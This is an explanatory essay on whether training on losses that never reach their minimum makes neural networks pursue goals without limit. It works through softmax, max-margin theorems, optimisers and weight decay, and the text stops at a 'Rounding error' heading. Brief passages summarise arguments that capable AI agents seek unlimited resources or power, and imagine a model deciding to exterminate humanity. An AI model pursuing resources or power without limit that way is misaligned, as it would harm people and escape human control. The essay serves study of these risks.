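# Does gradient descent on unbounded losses produce policies that pursue goals without limit?

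## Losses, policies and goals: the argument to be tested

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which measures the network's errors with a single number, the loss, and repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Many networks, including language models, train on a loss that can approach zero but never reach it. With such a loss, a slightly better setting of the parameters always exists, so training could in principle continue forever.

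Some people infer from this mathematics that if training can always lower the loss further, the resulting system will always seek more of whatever it pursues. A system set to earn money or collect rubbish would keep going for as long as more was available. The opposite of such unlimited pursuit is satiation, as when a thirsty person drinks, stops, and drinks again some hours later.

### One small network

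*Softmax Regression*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a small network that classifies a four-pixel image as a cat, a chicken or a dog. For each animal, the network multiplies the four pixel values by four weights, then adds the products and one more number, the bias. The sum is that animal's logit, an unnormalised score. Three animals therefore need twelve weights and three biases, or fifteen parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters and many layers, but it also ends by computing one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

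Suppose that for one image the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. These are not yet probabilities, since they add up to 3.5, and a logit can also be negative. The softmax function converts them. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total:

p(chicken) = exp(2.2) / (exp(1.0) + exp(2.2) + exp(0.3)) = 9.03 / 13.09 = 0.69

Cat gets a probability of 0.21 and dog 0.10. Only the differences between logits affect these values, so adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

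The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. Softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly 1, so the loss is always above zero.

Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. For cross-entropy, this slope is the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for chicken and 0 for the others. The slopes here are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10. Training adjusts the weights and biases so that the logits move against these slopes, which raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two. If one step shifted the logits by exactly these amounts, they would become 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20, the probability of chicken would rise to 0.78, and the loss would fall to about 0.25. Chicken was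 already the network's best guess, so the step would change only its confidence.

The same fifteen parameters could run a robot. The four inputs would be sensor readings, such as the battery level and the distance to the charger, instead of pixels. The three outputs would be actions instead of animals: enter the next room to look for rubbish, return to the charger, or stand still. The network would then give a probability for each action in each situation, and a rule that does this is called a policy. A language model is also a policy, with tokens as its actions.

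The robot learns from a reward, a number that rates what happened, rather than from being told which action was correct. It might get one point for each piece of rubbish and minus ten for a flat battery. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy so that it earns more reward, and policy gradient methods do so with the same kind of small parameter step as above. Sutton and Barto use a rubbish-collecting robot as one of the examples in their textbook on reinforcement learning, and write in its *Introduction* that the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward" over the long run. This is part of their definition of a reinforcement learning problem, and they warn in the same chapter that failing to distinguish the problem from the methods for solving it causes confusion. A policy is what a method produces as it works on the problem. Whether a particular policy has come to pursue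 reward, or anything else, depends on how it behaves, which the definition doesn't settle.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

The loss in the example is "unbounded" only in a loose sense. Cross-entropy has a floor at zero:

loss = −log p, which is above 0 for every p below 1 and approaches 0 as p approaches 1

The loss may have a floor that no setting of the parameters reaches. Similarly, a cup of coffee cooling on a table gets closer to room temperature every minute but, in the simple textbook model, never reaches it.

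The reason is easy to see by multiplying all fifteen parameters by the same factor. Every logit grows by that factor, the ranking of the three animals stays the same, and the loss falls:

| Parameters multiplied by | Probability of chicken | Loss | Upward push on the chicken logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.00255 | 0.00255 |
| 10 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | 0.000006 |

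A larger factor always gives a lower loss, so no factor is the best. The push towards larger values shrinks with each line of the table, an effect called saturation.

This reasoning needs separable data, meaning training data that some setting of the parameters classifies without error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that for linear classifiers, which draw a flat boundary between two classes, the loss on such data can come as close to zero as one likes, but no finite set of weights brings either the loss or its gradient to zero. The paper contrasts this with the squared loss, the square of the difference between a prediction and a target number. When a network should output 20 and does, its squared loss is exactly zero and gradient descent makes no further change. Cross-entropy can also have a reachable minimum when the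 data are ambiguous. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a T-shirt with probability 0.4. The expected loss is then lowest when the network reports exactly those probabilities, which requires a gap of only about 0.41 between the two classes' logits.

Some objectives have no floor at all. The standard example comes from unlearning, the attempt to make a language model forget private or copyrighted text. One method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on that text, so that the cross-entropy goes up. As Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out, this is the same as running gradient descent on

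objective = log p, which falls towards minus infinity as p approaches 0

The objective is −2.3 when p is one in ten, −6.9 when p is one in a thousand and −13.8 when p is one in a million, and it keeps falling without limit as p approaches zero. The slope with respect to the logit does not shrink as p falls. When p is one in a thousand, the slope is 0.999, close to its maximum of 1. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes gradient ascent as divergent, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of any intrinsic limit on what the method maximises.

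The word has yet another use, for goals. A goal is unbounded in this sense if more of some quantity is always better. Writing U(x) for how good it is to have an amount x,

U(x + 1) > U(x) for every x, the simplest case being U(x) = x

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast people's desire for oxygen with their desire for money in *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but on land the same person does not stockpile oxygen canisters. Most people who saw an easy way to become vastly richer, however, would take it. A goal that can be met could be written, for example, as U(x) = −(x − 20)², which is highest at 20 and falls off on both sides, as with a thermostat. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents with goals of roughly this type, which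 aim to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target.

A goal can be unbounded in this sense even though its value has a ceiling. The function U(x) = 1 − exp(−x) never exceeds 1, but it always rises as x increases. It approaches its upper limit without reaching it, much as cross-entropy loss approaches its lower limit. This similarity is probably a large part of why the inference from loss to goal feels natural. But a loss takes in the network's parameters and scores its outputs on training data, while a goal ranks states of the world, such as a house with more or less rubbish in it. Developers compute the loss during training, and the network does not ordinarily receive it as an input.

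### Four meanings of "extreme"

People also say that training drives a network to an "extreme", and this can mean at least four things.

It can mean large parameters, usually measured by the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters), which grows tenfold from the first line of the table above to the last. It can also mean near-certain outputs, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The two occur together in the table, but either can occur without the other. Raising all three biases by 1,000 makes the parameters enormous but leaves the probabilities at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, because softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. Conversely, if the pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, quite small weights can produce near-certain outputs.

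Unusual actions are extreme in a more ordinary sense: few people would take them, or the training data seldom contain them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "extreme" in this way in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* when he imagines models that extrapolate moral ideas too far, such as a system that decides to exterminate humanity because humans eat animals. How unusual an action is differs from how probable the policy makes it. A robot might return to its charger with probability 0.9999 when the battery is low, which is nearly certain but ordinary. If another robot gives a probability of 0.05 to driving down the stairs, it will occasionally do something very odd, even though it usually won't.

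A robot engaged in unlimited pursuit would clean the house, then the neighbours' house, then the rest of the street, and would not stop however much rubbish it had collected. Each action might look normal, since the robot only rolls forward and picks up wrappers. Unlimited pursuit is a pattern across situations, so the probability of one action in one situation cannot reveal it. An observer would have to vary how much rubbish there is, or how much the robot already has, and see whether it ever stops collecting.

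### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the inference from the loss to the behaviour takes four premises:

1. The loss has no finite minimiser, so training never stops pushing on the parameters.
2. The push drives the network to an extreme.
3. Extreme parameters mean extreme behaviour.
4. Extreme behaviour means unlimited pursuit.

The conclusion is that a network trained on such a loss will pursue its goals without limit.

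Premise 1 is about a function, and "unbounded" here means that the function never attains its minimum. One variant starts instead from an objective such as log p, which has no lower bound, and a reinforcement learning variant starts from reward, where some policy always earns a little more than the present one. Premise 2 is about how the parameters change during training, and "extreme" refers to their size. (Soudry and colleagues also show that the weights of a linear classifier grow in the direction that gives the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples.) Premise 3 is about the network's behaviour rather than its parameters, and "extreme behaviour" might mean either near-certain outputs or unusual actions. Premise 4 moves from behaviour in single situations to a pattern of seeking more, however much has already been obtained.

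The word "extreme" appears in each of the last three premises, and the conclusion follows only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout or if something in the training makes extremeness in one sense lead to extremeness in the next. Suppose that the robot's parameters grow and it becomes almost certain to enter the next room whenever it sees rubbish through the door. For it to pursue its goal without limit, the probability of continuing would also have to stay high in other situations, such as when the house is clean, the bin is full, or the owner has told it to stop.

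The best-known argument for expecting unlimited pursuit of goals rests on an agent's preferences rather than on the loss. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind with many preferences will want all the resources it can get if even one of them can never be fully satisfied. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that trained restraint would not last in a superintelligence, because planning without restraint is simpler and more stable than planning with it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related formal argument that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people really want, will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what they want. A broader argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a wide variety of agents will seek it. In *What power seeking theorems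 do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad summarises this view and doubts that the existing theorems support it. Amodei doubts how such arguments picture the agent. He calls it a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically far more complex, though he still thinks some could develop persistent and destructive behaviour. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* takes an intermediate position, arguing that some unintended motivations in AI systems may take few resources to satisfy and that developers could satisfy them, but that this would not keep people safe from systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

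## What gradient descent does when the minimum is never reached

The first two premises, that training never stops updating the parameters and that these updates drive the network to an extreme, concern only the training process. A model with a single weight is enough to show how far and how fast the updates move a weight.

### One weight, one example

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and one training example, whose correct answer is "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is what softmax gives when there are two answers and their logits differ by w. The cross-entropy loss is then

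loss = log(1 + e^(−w))

The slope of this loss is −1/(1 + e^w), or minus the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Mathematicians often replace the small steps of gradient descent with a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which w changes at a rate equal to the downward slope:

dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w)

Time here is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.01, t = 1,000 corresponds to 100,000 steps. Rearranging gives (1 + e^w) dw = dt, and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

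w + e^w = t + 1

Once t is large, e^w dwarfs w, so e^w is close to t and w is close to log t (the natural logarithm).

| Time t | Weight w | Probability of "yes" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the weight. Reaching a weight of 13.8 takes a thousand times as long as reaching 6.9, and reaching 100 would take about 3 × 10^43 units of time.

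For comparison, consider a model that should output 20, whose output is simply w and whose loss is half the squared error, (w − 20)²/2. Gradient flow now gives dw/dt = 20 − w, so w = 20(1 − e^(−t)), which is already 19.999 at t = 10 but never reaches exactly 20 in finite time. Under both losses, the gradient keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The difference is that the weight converges to 20 under this loss and grows without limit under the other.

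### Scale and direction

With more than one weight, there is also the question of which way the weights grow. Take the rubbish-collecting robot again, with its battery level measured from 0 to 10 and only two choices, to collect or to return to the charger. The training examples have it return at levels 0 and 1 and collect at levels 3, 6 and 9. The model computes

score = w₁ × battery level + w₂

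and gives collecting a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The boundary between the two choices is the battery level at which the score is zero. Any boundary between 1 and 3 classifies all five examples correctly.

As in the animal classifier, multiplying all the weights by the same factor changes only the model's confidence. The scale of the weights therefore sets that confidence, and their direction (the ratio of the weights to one another) sets where the boundary lies. Only the scale has to grow for the loss to approach zero.

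Soudry and colleagues worked out what happens to both. They assume that the data are linearly separable, that the loss is smooth and falls towards zero with an exponential tail, and that gradient descent uses a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and its boundary has the largest margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t in the rest. For the robot, ŵ is (1, −2), which gives a score of battery level − 2. The boundary therefore tends to 2, halfway between the nearest examples on either side.

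Soudry and colleagues also give a formula for the value at which the remainder settles in cases like this one. For the robot under gradient flow, it gives these figures:

| Time t | Weight w₁ | Boundary | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 1.93 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.0 | 1.97 | 0.000005 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 26.8 | 1.98 | 0.000000000005 |

From the first line to the last, the weight more than quadruples while the boundary moves by about a twentieth of one battery level. The boundary also approaches its final position slowly. Between the first two lines, the loss falls a thousandfold, but the boundary's distance from 2 only halves. In general, the loss falls as 1/t, while the error in the direction falls as 1/log t for almost all datasets. The direction converges more slowly because the remainder in the formula stays about the same size and becomes negligible only when log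 t is much larger.

### Why the nearest examples decide

Suppose that at some point in training the boundary is at 2.5 and w₁ is 10. The score is then 5 at battery level 3 and −15 at level 1, both on the correct side. Under an exponential-tailed loss, an example whose score is u away from zero on the correct side contributes about e^(−u) times its input values to the gradient. The factor e^(−u) is 0.0067 for the example at level 3 and 0.0000003 for the example at level 1. The examples at levels 6 and 9, with scores of 35 and 65, contribute almost nothing.

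The example at level 3 therefore determines the next steps almost alone. These steps raise its score, partly by steepening the slope and partly by moving the boundary down towards level 1. As the boundary nears 2, the score of the example at level 1 falls behind and its push catches up. The pushes from these two nearest examples then hold the boundary in place while both keep increasing the scale. Soudry and colleagues use this reasoning in their proof sketch. As the scale grows, the gradient becomes a combination of only the nearest examples, known as support vectors, and so do the accumulated weights.

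*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) generalizes this by separating the maximum-margin direction from the directions orthogonal to it. The data are separable along the maximum-margin direction, so moving further along it lowers the loss on every example. The support vectors are not separable in the orthogonal directions, where a move that lowers the loss on one raises it on another. The loss therefore has a finite minimum in the orthogonal directions but none along the maximum-margin direction, so the scale of the weights can diverge while their direction converges.

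According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), standard theory predicts that classifiers with a large margin do well on new data, so the theorem helps explain why networks trained without any explicit restraint on their weights often generalise.

Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training images, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory predicts this combination, because the growth in scale has the practical effect of making the network overconfident. The network becomes more confident about every image, including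 those it gets wrong, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Other losses

The exponential tail matters to this result. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proved that, given some technical conditions, linear models still approach the maximum-margin boundary under a wide family of losses whose slopes shrink faster than any power of the score. They may not approach it when the slope shrinks only as a power. Suppose the slope is 1/u² at a score of u. An example with a score of 10 then has four times the weight in the gradient of one with a score of 20. If training multiplies both scores by a hundred, the ratio is still four, so the distant examples keep influencing the boundary. With an exponential tail, the ratio starts at about 22,000 and grows to e¹⁰⁰⁰ after the same scaling.

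A heavier tail also makes the weights grow faster. With a slope of 1/w², the single weight from the first example would grow like the cube root of 3t, reaching about 144 at t = 1,000,000 instead of 13.8. The hinge loss, by contrast, is exactly zero once every example clears a fixed score. Nacson and colleagues note that gradient descent then typically stops at finite weights, which depend on where it started.

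The slow growth also depends on the steps shrinking with the gradient. Nacson and colleagues studied normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by the current loss to compensate for the shrinking gradient. With their schedule of step sizes and an exponential loss, a single weight would reach about 2,000 after a million steps. The gap between the margin and its maximum also closes much faster, as log t/√t instead of 1/log t. When they trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits, a similar method reached a test error of 1.4%, compared with 1.91% for ordinary gradient descent.

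### Other optimisers

Developers usually train language models with Adam, or a variant of it, instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides that parameter's step by the square root of the average. Parameters with small gradients therefore move about as fast as those with large ones.

The choice of optimizer changes the direction in which the weights grow. Suppose a model is trained on one example with two input values, 3 and 1, and the correct answer "yes". Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam raises them equally. Both trained models classify the example correctly, but given a new input of 1 and −2, the model trained with gradient descent outputs "yes" (3 − 2 = 1) and the one trained with Adam outputs "no" (1 − 2 = −1).

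*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves the general result for linear classifiers that Adam approaches the boundary with the largest max-norm margin, which measures the size of a weight vector by its largest single weight. Gradient descent instead maximises the Euclidean margin. For many learning rate schedules, Adam gets close to its boundary in polynomial time, while gradient descent approaches its own at a logarithmic pace.

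However, programmers add a tiny constant, ε, to the number Adam divides by, so that it never divides by zero. The default in the software library PyTorch is 0.00000001. Once training has made the gradients far smaller than ε, Adam divides them all by almost the same number and so turns into gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated when this happens. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the step number, the updates come to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the default. But the boundary is then still close to the max-norm optimum. Moving it most of the way to the Euclidean optimum takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, and 1/ε is 100 million for the default. If the learning rate falls as one over the step number,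 the wait becomes exponential. Actual training runs may therefore never approach the limit in the theorem.

How developers feed in the data also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, when it sees one example at a time, converges to the boundary with the largest Euclidean margin. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) recounts that an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, maximises a different margin, based on the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch an input. The choice of optimiser thus affects which boundary a linear classifier approaches, and sometimes how quickly, but in each of these results the classifier does approach one.

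### Deep networks

Everything so far concerns models with one layer of weights. The best-understood deep networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the parameters by a positive factor c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A network that uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is homogeneous if it has no biases, and L is its number of layers. For example, doubling every parameter of a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its outputs by eight.

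*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theorem to homogeneous networks. It assumes an exponential-tailed loss and a network that at some point classifies all its training examples correctly, with a loss below a certain threshold. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin (the margin after dividing out the scale of the parameters) never decreases. Any direction in which the parameters settle also satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the largest margin. A largest-margin solution must satisfy these conditions, but other solutions can too, so the result is weaker than for linear models.

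The norm of the parameters grows even more slowly than before, as (log t)^(1/L). In a three-layer network, training for a million units of time instead of a thousand would make the norm only about a quarter larger. But the outputs depend on the cube of the norm, so they still grow like log t.

Lyu and Li left open whether the direction settles, and gave an artificial example of a homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2020 that this cannot happen for gradient flow on homogeneous networks made from standard components, whose mathematical form does not allow endless oscillation. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends both results to networks that are only approximately homogeneous when their parameters are large. These include networks with biases, smoother alternatives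 to ReLU, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The norm still diverges as a root of log t, and the direction converges.

Cai and colleagues' theory leaves out two standard parts of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. One is the normalisation layer, which rescales its input to a standard size. Enlarging the weights just before it barely changes its output, so the network gains little or nothing from their growth. The other is softmax attention, which gives each earlier token an attention weight between 0 and 1, however large the numbers going in. They have not extended the theory to these parts, but they expect that this is possible.

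Depth also affects Adam's bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) again finds the max-norm bias when the learning rate decays strongly. But *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that with a constant learning rate and more than two layers, Adam has no single margin that it always maximises, even in deep linear networks. Large gradients early in training have a lasting effect on Adam's running averages, so the final direction depends on the starting point.

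Gronich and Vardi also find that the loss falls exponentially instead of as 1/t. It falls this fast because those running averages retain past gradients. At a common setting, the average of the squared gradients can shrink by at most 0.1% per step. If the gradients shrink faster than the square root of this average, Adam's steps get smaller and the loss falls more slowly. If they shrink more slowly, the steps stay large and the loss falls faster. These effects balance when the loss falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 2,000 steps. After a million steps, the lowest score on the training examples would be about 500, compared with roughly 14 under gradient descent.

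These calculations leave out ε, which in practice eventually slows Adam down. Gronich and Vardi checked them by training three-layer networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits. With ε set to zero, and with constant or moderately decaying learning rates, the loss fell at close to the predicted speed until it reached 10^(−20).

Lyu and Li took the scale much further by training a convolutional network on handwritten digits and raising the learning rate as the loss fell. After 9,000 passes through the data, the loss was below 10^(−800), which means that the correct digit's logit led the others by more than 1,800. Even with such extreme confidence, the network still only classified handwritten digits.

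### Predicting the next token

Language models also differ from these classifiers in that the same context can have several correct continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", where the next word might be "doctor" or "lawyer" but not "run".

Suppose that in the training text "doctor" follows three times as often as "lawyer", and no other word ever follows. The best prediction matches these frequencies, 75% and 25%. The loss cannot fall below 0.56, the entropy of this distribution, which measures how unpredictable the next word is. Thrampoulidis proves that gradient descent splits the weights into two parts. One part sets the gaps between the logits of words that do occur, and it converges to finite values. The logit of "doctor" settles log 3, or about 1.1, above that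 of "lawyer". The other part lowers the logits of words that never occur. Softmax cannot give a word such as "run" a probability of exactly zero, so this part grows forever, again in a maximum-margin direction.

Gradient descent therefore still never reaches the minimum, but the endless growth only pushes the probabilities of words that never appeared in that context toward zero, without making the most common word's probability approach one.

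The proof covers only the last layer of a model, with a fixed list of numbers representing each context. It also requires data that allow the two parts to coexist, which Thrampoulidis can guarantee when each list contains more numbers than there are different contexts. Real language models use lists of thousands of numbers and train on far more contexts than that. He suggests that adding layers could have the same effect as using longer lists, but the proof does not cover the added layers.

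### The first two premises

Premise 1 is correct for cross-entropy on separable data and, in next-token prediction, for words that never occur. Premise 2 is correct if "extreme" refers to the scale of the parameters, which has no limit. Under plain gradient descent, however, the scale grows so slowly that early stopping or noisy data can easily end the growth long before the parameters become large. Growth can be much faster with Adam. But the direction of the weights, which determines a classifier's decision boundary, converges under the conditions of these theorems.

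For the robot, the boundary settles at a battery level of 2. More training makes it more likely to collect rubbish above that level and return to the charger below it. The calculation doesn't include the amount of rubbish collected or any other quantity in the world that the robot could accumulate. The theorem gives a boundary between labelled examples. If those examples had shown a robot that stops after ten pieces of rubbish, the same growth in scale would have made it more likely to stop.

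## What halts the growth in practice

The theorems about unlimited growth assume that the training data are separable, that training never ends, that nothing penalises large weights, and that the arithmetic is exact. Real training usually breaks several of these assumptions, and breaking just one can keep the weights finite.

### Contradictory examples

Suppose that in a model's training text, token A follows a certain context 70% of the time and token B follows it 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of p and B the rest, the average loss is

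loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

As with "doctor" and "lawyer", the loss is lowest when the model matches these frequencies, which here means the two logits differ by log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the gap is larger, training lowers A's logit.

| Gap between the logits | Probability of A | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.51 |
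| 10 | 0.99995 | 3.00 |

When the gap is large, greater confidence increases the loss by about 0.3 for each further unit of gap, because B still occurs 30% of the time.

A single contradictory example also stops the growth for the rubbish-collecting robot. Its five training examples had it return to the charger at battery levels 0 and 1 and collect at levels 3, 6 and 9. If a sixth example has it return at level 4, no boundary can classify all six correctly. The weight w₁ then settles at about 0.93 and the boundary at about 3.55, so the robot collects at level 4 with a probability of 0.60, however long training continues.

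Many datasets are partly separable. Ji and Telgarsky show in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) that any dataset for a linear classifier splits into a largest separable part and a remainder with a single finite optimum. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that gradient descent converges to this optimum in the directions the remainder spans. In the perpendicular directions, it behaves as it does on separable data. Thrampoulidis found the same kind of split in next-token prediction, between the words that follow a context and those that do not.

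### Contexts that occur only once

The example with A and B assumes that the same context occurs many times, but long passages of text rarely repeat. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed 360 billion tokens of training text and looked up contexts from other documents. For the median token, the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the training text was six tokens long. For more than half of all tokens, the longest matching run had only one continuation in the index. A full context of several thousand tokens will therefore usually occur once, with one next token. In principle, a model could keep lowering its loss on that context forever, just as it could on an image with a single label.

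In practice, this depends on how much the model can memorise. A model that cannot store every passage has to treat similar contexts alike, and similar contexts often continue differently, as in the case of A and B. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random data and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025).

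*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes training a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens without repeating any document. A model of this size can store about 5.8 billion bits by Morris and colleagues' estimate, or one bit for every 70 training tokens. Its final loss was about 2.6 nats (3.7 bits) per token on both training text and held-out text. Memorisation could therefore have lowered the training loss by well under 1%.

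Repeated passes over a small dataset are different. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens. By the same estimate, these models had room to memorise 5.4 bits per token. The best held-out loss that Kim and colleagues projected for a single model of any size was 4.9 bits per token, so the models may have had room to memorise nearly everything they could not predict. With more passes, the held-out loss first fell and then rose as the models overfitted.

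*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) describes a more extreme case, in which language models train on a small set of texts until the loss is close to zero. The models then make near-certain predictions even on new text. One gave "United" a probability of 92.8% after "Manchester", although it had given "Manchester" a probability near zero. Neither word occurred in the small training set.

### Stopping early

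Developers can also stop training before the model becomes too confident. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this helps when the correct probabilities are known. Each input is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. A fixed set of true weights determines the probability that an input's label is "yes", and the label is then drawn at random with that probability, so even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong. The model is a linear classifier with at least as many weights as training examples, so the training data are almost surely separable, even though the population is not.

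If gradient descent runs forever, the average loss on new examples, called the population logistic risk, goes to infinity because the final boundary misclassifies some new examples and the loss on each of these grows in proportion to the weights. For example, if one new example in ten has a score of 5 on the wrong side, these mistakes add about 0.5 to the average loss. When the weights are a hundred times larger, the same mistakes add about 50. The model also remains badly calibrated, so its probabilities do not match how often the answer is "yes".

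If gradient descent stops at the right time, the loss on new examples approaches the lowest possible value as the number of training examples grows, and the model's probabilities approach the true ones. Wu and colleagues prove this for every problem of this kind.

Early stopping can also improve the decisions themselves. For a class of these problems in which only a few features matter, Wu and colleagues prove that any classifier that fits all n training examples has an error rate above the best possible by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log n). Halving this amount requires increasing the number of examples from n to n⁴, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Such classifiers need exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

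It is hard to know when to stop training. In one version of the theorem, training ends as soon as the training loss falls to the level that the true weights would give. Nobody knows the true weights in a real problem, so this is not a practical algorithm, as Wu and colleagues point out. Developers often watch the loss on held-out data instead, but a model's calibration can change quickly between one possible stopping point and the next. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that when language models were fine-tuned for ten passes over the training data, one measure of how well their confidence tracked the quality of their answers fell by as much as 0.29 in a single pass.

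### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the loss for each weight w, where λ sets the strength. In the model with one weight and one example, the loss pushes the weight up by 1/(1 + e^w) and the penalty pulls it down by λw. The weight stops where the two are equal:

1/(1 + e^w) = λw

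The left side falls as w rises and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution for every positive λ.

| Penalty strength λ | Final weight | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 0.9993 |

Even a very weak penalty therefore creates a finite optimum. Its effect is similar to that of early stopping. Wu and colleagues compared the weight vector after a training time of t with the one that minimises the loss under a penalty of strength 1/t. For any smooth, convex loss, the two vectors differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one.

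Developers often train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. When successive gradients agree, an Adam step is about as large as the learning rate, however small the gradients are. Weight decay shrinks each weight w by λw times the learning rate, where λ is the decay coefficient. Even a weight that every gradient pushes in the same direction therefore stops growing near 1/λ, which is 10 at the common setting of 0.1. Gradients from different batches often conflict, so most weights stay far below this limit.

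Weight decay matters most when the training data repeat. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares conventional billion-parameter language models trained with and without weight decay. On 96 billion different tokens, the models learned faster without it. When the training data were one billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing weight decay severely worsened the held-out loss. The parameter norm was larger without weight decay in both cases.

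Kim and colleagues likewise found that their largest models, which made eight passes over the data, did best with a weight decay of 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than the usual 0.1 whenever the models trained on the data only once, but a lower loss when they trained for long enough on 250 million repeated tokens. One would expect this if conflicts between similar contexts already restrain the weights on fresh text, while repetition lets the model fit each passage separately.

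### Rounding error

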